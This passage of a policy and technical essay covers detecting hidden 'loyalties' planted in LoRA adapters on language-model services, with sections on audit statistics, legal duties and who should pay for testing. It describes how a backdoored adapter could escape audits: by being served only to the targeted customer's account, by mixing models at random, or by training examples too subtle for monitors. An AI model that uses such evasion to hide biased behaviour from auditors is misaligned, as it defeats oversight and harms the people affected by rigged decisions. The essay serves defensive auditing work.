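
M = (average agreement between two trusted answers) + (average agreement between two of the service's answers) − 2 × (average agreement between one of each)

Suppose two trusted answers agree at 20 of 50 positions, and two of the service's answers also agree at 20, but a trusted answer and a service answer agree at only 17. M is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If the models are identical, M should be close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large M gets by chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets and recalculating it.

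With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11. They also fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were about programming and the prompts came from Wikipedia. However, this experiment used full fine-tuning rather than LoRA.

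In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) present a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor uses a trusted copy of the model to generate many answers to the same prompt, then ranks the service's answer among them by how predictable its words are. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. The researchers tried several substitutes, including fine-tuned models, and their test detected substitutes better than Gao and colleagues' test did with the same number of requests.

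The most direct evidence about adapters comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They made 58 slightly altered versions of each of five small models, some with rank-8 LoRA updates. To detect the changes, their method sends the letter "x" and reads the probabilities the service reports for the first token of its reply. It outperformed two other methods overall, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year, but all three methods performed poorly on the LoRA updates.

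The LoRA updates were tiny. In the smallest model, one LoRA training step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of full fine-tuning. Even 256 LoRA steps changed them only about as much as one full fine-tuning step. Both methods also used the same very low learning rate, although LoRA training normally uses a much higher one. An adapter like Lamerton and Roger's, trained on about 60,000 examples, would probably be much easier to detect.

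Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, reported probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for probabilities by searching for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a tiny change in the weights can then change which token the model outputs. On the same collection of altered models, this text-only method did about as well as methods that read probabilities.

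With methods like these, an outsider can detect that something has changed, but can't tell whether it was a new adapter or a different kind of GPU. In over four months of hourly checks on 189 endpoints, the 2025 study found 37 suspected changes. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details.

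Other recent tests are designed to identify the base model rather than the adapter. *AdaptPrint* (2026) traced two LoRA-adapted models back to their Llama base model. A test that recognises the base model despite its adapter will probably be poor at distinguishing one adapter from another. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts that a model only just remembers, and selects those whose answers, right or wrong, stay the same under different settings.

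In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) identify a model by asking it to choose things like letters, numbers and colours at random, because each model tends to pick different ones. With 250 requests, which they estimate cost less than five cents, they could usually tell 16 models apart. They tested whole models rather than adapters on a shared base, and the same model sometimes failed the test when a service's settings changed.

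*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers of AI models. It warns that passing the test doesn't prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the samples collected.

### How much evidence each token provides

The easiest case for an outside auditor is one in which the auditor has both the approved model and the suspected one. The auditor can then calculate the probability that each gives to every token in an answer. If P(v) is the approved model's probability for token v and Q(v) is the suspected model's, the token provides

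ln(Q(v)/P(v))

nats of evidence for the suspected model. The auditor adds these up over the whole text. When the suspected model wrote the text, the average per token is the divergence between the two models. Lamerton and Roger's figure of 0.0043 nats puts the base model first, but for models this similar the order makes little difference. The auditor therefore needs about

3/0.0043 ≈ 700 tokens

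to collect 3 nats. Since e³ is about 20, the text would then typically be 20 times as likely under the suspected model. An auditor who began with a 5% suspicion would end with one of about 51%.

The total varies from text to text, and three nats is the average. If the differences are small and spread evenly, the variance of the total is about twice its mean, so the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.4 nats. About one 700-token text in nine would then point to the wrong model. With 2,300 tokens, or four to five recommendations, the average rises to 10 nats and about one text in 80 would point to the wrong model.

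This is not much text, but the figure is for distinguishing a loyal adapter from no adapter. The agency needs to distinguish a loyal adapter from a fair one trained on the same forms, and those two might produce nearly identical text except when the favoured contractor is in a close contest. In the earlier example, where the loyalty strongly affects one token in 100,000, the average divergence was 0.00003 nats per token. Collecting 3 nats would take 100,000 tokens, and almost all of the evidence would come from one of them.

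The auditor also rarely has the suspected adapter. Picking the right one from a list of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes another ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of evidence, or about 1,600 more tokens at the original rate. Without a list, the auditor can only look for text that is unusual for the approved model and doesn't know what kind of difference to expect.

Hidden probabilities make the work harder still. If the service reported its probabilities, a single request could reveal that the contractor's chance had risen from 47.5% to 52.5%. If it returns only text, the agency has to repeat the same prompt and count the results. Even if it can calculate the 47.5% exactly on its own copy, it needs

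n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 784

answers for an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Numerical noise can hide small differences or be mistaken for them. The order in which a GPU adds numbers affects rounding, and that order can depend on which other requests are in the batch. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, always choosing the most likely token, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. Cai and colleagues compared several services with local copies of the same models on 100 prompts, and the outputs never matched exactly. An auditor who treated every difference as evidence of a substitution would therefore wrongly accuse honest providers.

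### Adapters that only some customers receive

An outside test is useful only if the auditor gets the same model as the users. A server can choose the adapter by account, so the supplier could apply a loyal adapter only to the agency's requests. A researcher testing from another account would then get answers from a fair model. The divergence on that account would be zero, so no amount of text from it would reveal the loyal adapter.

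Miao and colleagues note that a service may treat traffic differently if it looks like an audit, and Zhu and colleagues allow for a service that chooses the model by the prompt or the customer's past requests. Even mixing models at random can evade detection. Cai and colleagues found that when about a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one.

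The agency should therefore test through its own account, using the documents its staff send anyway. Zhu and colleagues' test suits this because it requires only one answer to each ordinary prompt, so the agency could apply it to recommendations it has already received. The agency would need its own copies of the base model and the approved adapter, and its contract would have to require the supplier to provide them.

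### Identity and content

If an inspector obtains a complete, attested record and every digest matches, the inspector knows which adapter helped write the recommendation, but not whether the adapter is fair. If the agency's tests missed a hidden loyalty, the record shows only that the adapter used was the one the agency approved.

Conversely, an auditor might find an adapter on the supplier's server that clearly favours one contractor, but have no record that the server ever applied it to a bid. A losing bidder would need to show both that the adapter favours the winner and that the server used it for this contract.

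The agency should also keep a copy of every adapter it approves, along with the matching base model. It cannot reconstruct a file from its digest, and it will need the files to test the adapter again when better methods become available.

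## Who has a duty to test the adapter

The auditors tested the agency's base model, but it isn't clear that anyone had a legal duty to test it with "tender-forms" attached. A rule can require tests of the base model, of a modified model, or of the service that staff use. Only a duty to test the service is certain to cover the adapter. The AI laws in Europe, Illinois and California mostly concern base models and the companies that make them.

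### Europe's one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider too. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said they do only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

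An ordinary adapter comes nowhere near this. By the usual estimate, training takes 6 operations per weight for each token of text. For a base model with 7 billion weights, trained on 18 trillion tokens, that makes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) = 7.56 × 10²³ operations

and a third of it is 2.52 × 10²³. An adapter for the same model, trained on 10 million tokens, takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

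which is 600,000 times too little. Thinking Machines' estimate that LoRA needs about two thirds of the usual computation would put the adapter almost 900,000 times below the line.

The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the criterion compares only amounts of text. The supplier would have to train on 6 trillion tokens to become a provider. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 examples to teach a model a loyalty. Even at 1,000 tokens each, one pass through those examples is 60 million tokens, which is 100,000 times too few. Five hundred adapters trained on 10 million tokens each would, combined, still fall short by a factor of 1,200.

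If the supplier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ operations, and the adapter still took about 79,000 times less computation than that.

The European Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that most developers could build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. Its *General FAQ* explains that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The computation used in further training is a reasonable rough measure of how much more a model can do afterwards, but a poor measure of loyalty. Training a model to add three points to one contractor's bids takes little computation and leaves its general abilities unchanged.

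The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The one-third figure may have changed. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes 2026 guidelines on general-purpose models but doesn't mention the criterion.

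Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily bring a duty to test, either. The new provider would have to document the modification, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy. The documentation must include the results of any tests, but the Act explicitly requires model evaluations only for models with systemic risk.

### Who made the adapter

The position changes if the base model's developer trains the adapter. The Commission treats any change a provider makes to its model after the main training run, however small, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. The developer's adapter could therefore fall under these continuing duties, even if an identical file made by the agency's supplier would carry no model-level duty of its own.

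Fine-tuning services complicate this. Suppose the supplier uploads its examples to the base model's developer, which trains "tender-forms" and keeps the weights. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may help decide who modified the model, which would point to the developer. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, an FAQ from the Commission's AI Office also links responsibility to the level of modification and control over the resulting system.

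Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that a model still complies after an outsider makes a small modification. The law firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, even though it changed nothing. This would be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues counted 848 public adapters for one Llama model, and its developer can't have known what each of them did, let alone the private ones.

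### Rules that depend on the use

The AI Act also regulates finished AI systems by their intended use. Mayer Brown lists employment, education, law enforcement and border management among the "high-risk" uses, for which the main duties begin in December 2027. If the supplier sold the agency a system for ranking job applicants, it would have to test that system as sold, including the adapter. In most cases the supplier would do the testing itself, so the requirement would catch careless suppliers more often than dishonest ones.

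The uses Mayer Brown names don't include scoring companies' bids, so the agency could have stronger legal protection when the model helps hire a clerk than when it helps award a large contract.

The rules cover a high-risk system that was in service before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. It isn't clear whether a new adapter counts as a change of design, because it can change the system's answers completely while the program around it stays the same.

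### Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than the European rules by requiring outside audits of large AI developers. It is the first US law to do so, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a company that trains "frontier models" and earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The base model in the example above took about 130 times fewer, so it does not qualify.

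Even for a larger base model, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety procedures and publication. The auditor doesn't have to test every model, and the Act doesn't mention adapters or fine-tuning by customers. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but the developer sets out in its own safety framework how it decides which changes are substantial.

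A few rigged contracts also wouldn't count as a "catastrophic risk" under the Act. The term covers only certain kinds of incidents, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon, and a single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

An earlier version of the bill addressed modifications by outsiders. If an unaffiliated person modified a model, the original developer would not have counted as the developer of the new version, and that person would have counted only by meeting the definition independently. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, proposed deleting both provisions, and the final Act doesn't contain them. Without them, a lawyer could claim that anyone who adds an adapter to a frontier model has trained a new one, because the 10²⁶ operations include the original training run.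 It seems more natural to read the Act as covering only companies that do training on that scale themselves. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) likewise advises that the law isn't aimed at the tools most businesses customise in-house.

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires anyone to test an adapter. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for approving expert organisations that assess AI risks. The law expressly doesn't require any company to hire one. It refers to assessing a system or model "in operation", which would suit an adapted model well if a company volunteered for an assessment.

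The other law regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits a company's AI controls for compliance with state law must register and follow rules on independence, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The audit report must state its scope and list anything within that scope that the auditor didn't assess. An auditor hired to examine only the base model could leave the adapter out of the report, since it lies outside the scope. A careful reader at the agency would still see the scope and could ask about anything outside it.

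| Rule | What the duty attaches to | Effect on "tender-forms" |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The base model, and a modified model above about a third of the original computation | The supplier is far below the threshold |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | The finished system, for listed uses | They would cover the adapter if it ranked job applicants |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer's procedures for frontier models | None for a base model of this size; unclear for a frontier model |
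| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory for AI companies | A company may volunteer for an assessment |
| California AB 1405 | The auditor's registration, independence and reporting | The report's scope may show that nobody tested the adapter |

### What companies check without a specific duty

Some companies that fine-tune models for customers screen the training data for dangerous material. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to customer fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that a moderation system would check for unsafe training examples. Like the monitor that Lamerton and Roger tried, such a filter would probably miss examples that only give one contractor a few extra points. If the supplier trains the adapter on its own machines, the host receives only the finished file and has no examples to screen.

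Developers can also promise to retest a model after changing it. This promise can cover their own updates and the adapters they train or host, but not an adapter that a stranger attaches to a downloaded copy.

Public repositories mainly protect the computer that opens an adapter file. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and for suspicious code in pickle files, which can run commands when a program loads them. The newer safetensors format removes that danger by storing only numbers and a description of them. Neither measure protects against learned behaviour, such as a hidden loyalty.

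OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, includes malicious LoRA adapters among the supply-chain risks in its 2025 list for language-model applications. Its advice is voluntary and includes keeping a machine-readable bill of materials, which lists the name, version and supplier of each component in a product. CycloneDX, a widely used format for these lists, has supported machine-learning models since 2023.

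The agency's list should have separate entries for the base model and "tender-forms", each with its own supplier and digest. If it has only one entry, for "language model", the agency may never learn that there is an adapter to test. A complete list also helps after somebody finds a loyalty, because other customers can search their own lists for the same file. Like signatures and server records, though, a list can't reveal the loyalty itself.

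### Who should pay for testing

Testing every adapter would put a heavy burden on ordinary customisation. Suppose a thorough independent test costs $20,000. A service with 500 adapters would pay $10 million, and pay again for each round of updates. Many of these adapters may only do low-sensitivity work, such as writing letters in a company's house style. A small clinic might give up a useful adapter, or keep using it without telling anyone.

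There may also be too few people qualified to do the testing. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, the state's Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA called an earlier version of AB 1405 premature, arguing that it would require audits before there were comprehensive standards and qualified auditors. They were objecting to AI audits in general, but their argument is stronger for hidden loyalties, because nobody has measured how many of them a detector catches. A compulsory test that usually misses hidden loyalties could be expensive and give buyers false confidence.

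On the other hand, exempting all small adapters means that nobody has to examine the model that people actually use. It also gives a dishonest company an obvious place to hide things from auditors. An exemption based on computation is especially weak, because a hidden loyalty takes so little computation to train. The harm an adapter could do in its job is a better basis for deciding how much testing to require, and it would also spare the clinic's letter-writing adapter from unnecessary testing.

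The supplier is in the best position to pay for the test because it chose the training data, profits from the adapter and can spread the cost over its customers. A host with a thousand adapters can easily keep records of them but knows little about what each is for, and the base model's developer may know nothing about them. But a supplier that pays for the test shouldn't control it. Illinois's rule for its own audits would also work for adapters: the developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The agency could go further and choose the tester itself.

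### Testing according to use

In a workable system, the maker of an adapter that only changes tone or format might have to provide very little, perhaps a digest, the maker's name and a description of the training data. An adapter that affects jobs, loans or contracts should also undergo the name-swap test described earlier. The agency's test used a little over 200 bids, a modest amount of work for a contract worth millions. The supplier would have to repeat the test for every new version. It would also have to report a change of use, since an adapter made for writing summaries could later be used to rank bids.

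Government and military systems should get the strictest treatment, because a hidden loyalty there could serve someone who is trying to gain or keep power, but existing laws cover some of these uses least. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Illinois law excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. A government that wants these adapters tested will mostly have to require it through its procurement rules and contracts.

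Such a contract could require an independent team to test each adapter together with its base model, and could forbid the supplier from using any version that hasn't passed. For a military system, the testers would need security clearance and access to realistic classified documents, which the supplier may not be allowed to see. They should also report to someone outside the unit that uses the system, in case the unit's commander is the principal.

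In an emergency, strict approval rules can delay a new adapter that may fix a dangerous fault, because a full test would take weeks. The contract could let operators return to the last version that passed, or run the base model alone if it can do the job safely. If neither option is good enough, a senior official outside the unit could approve the untested adapter for a few days, with a record of every answer it helps produce.
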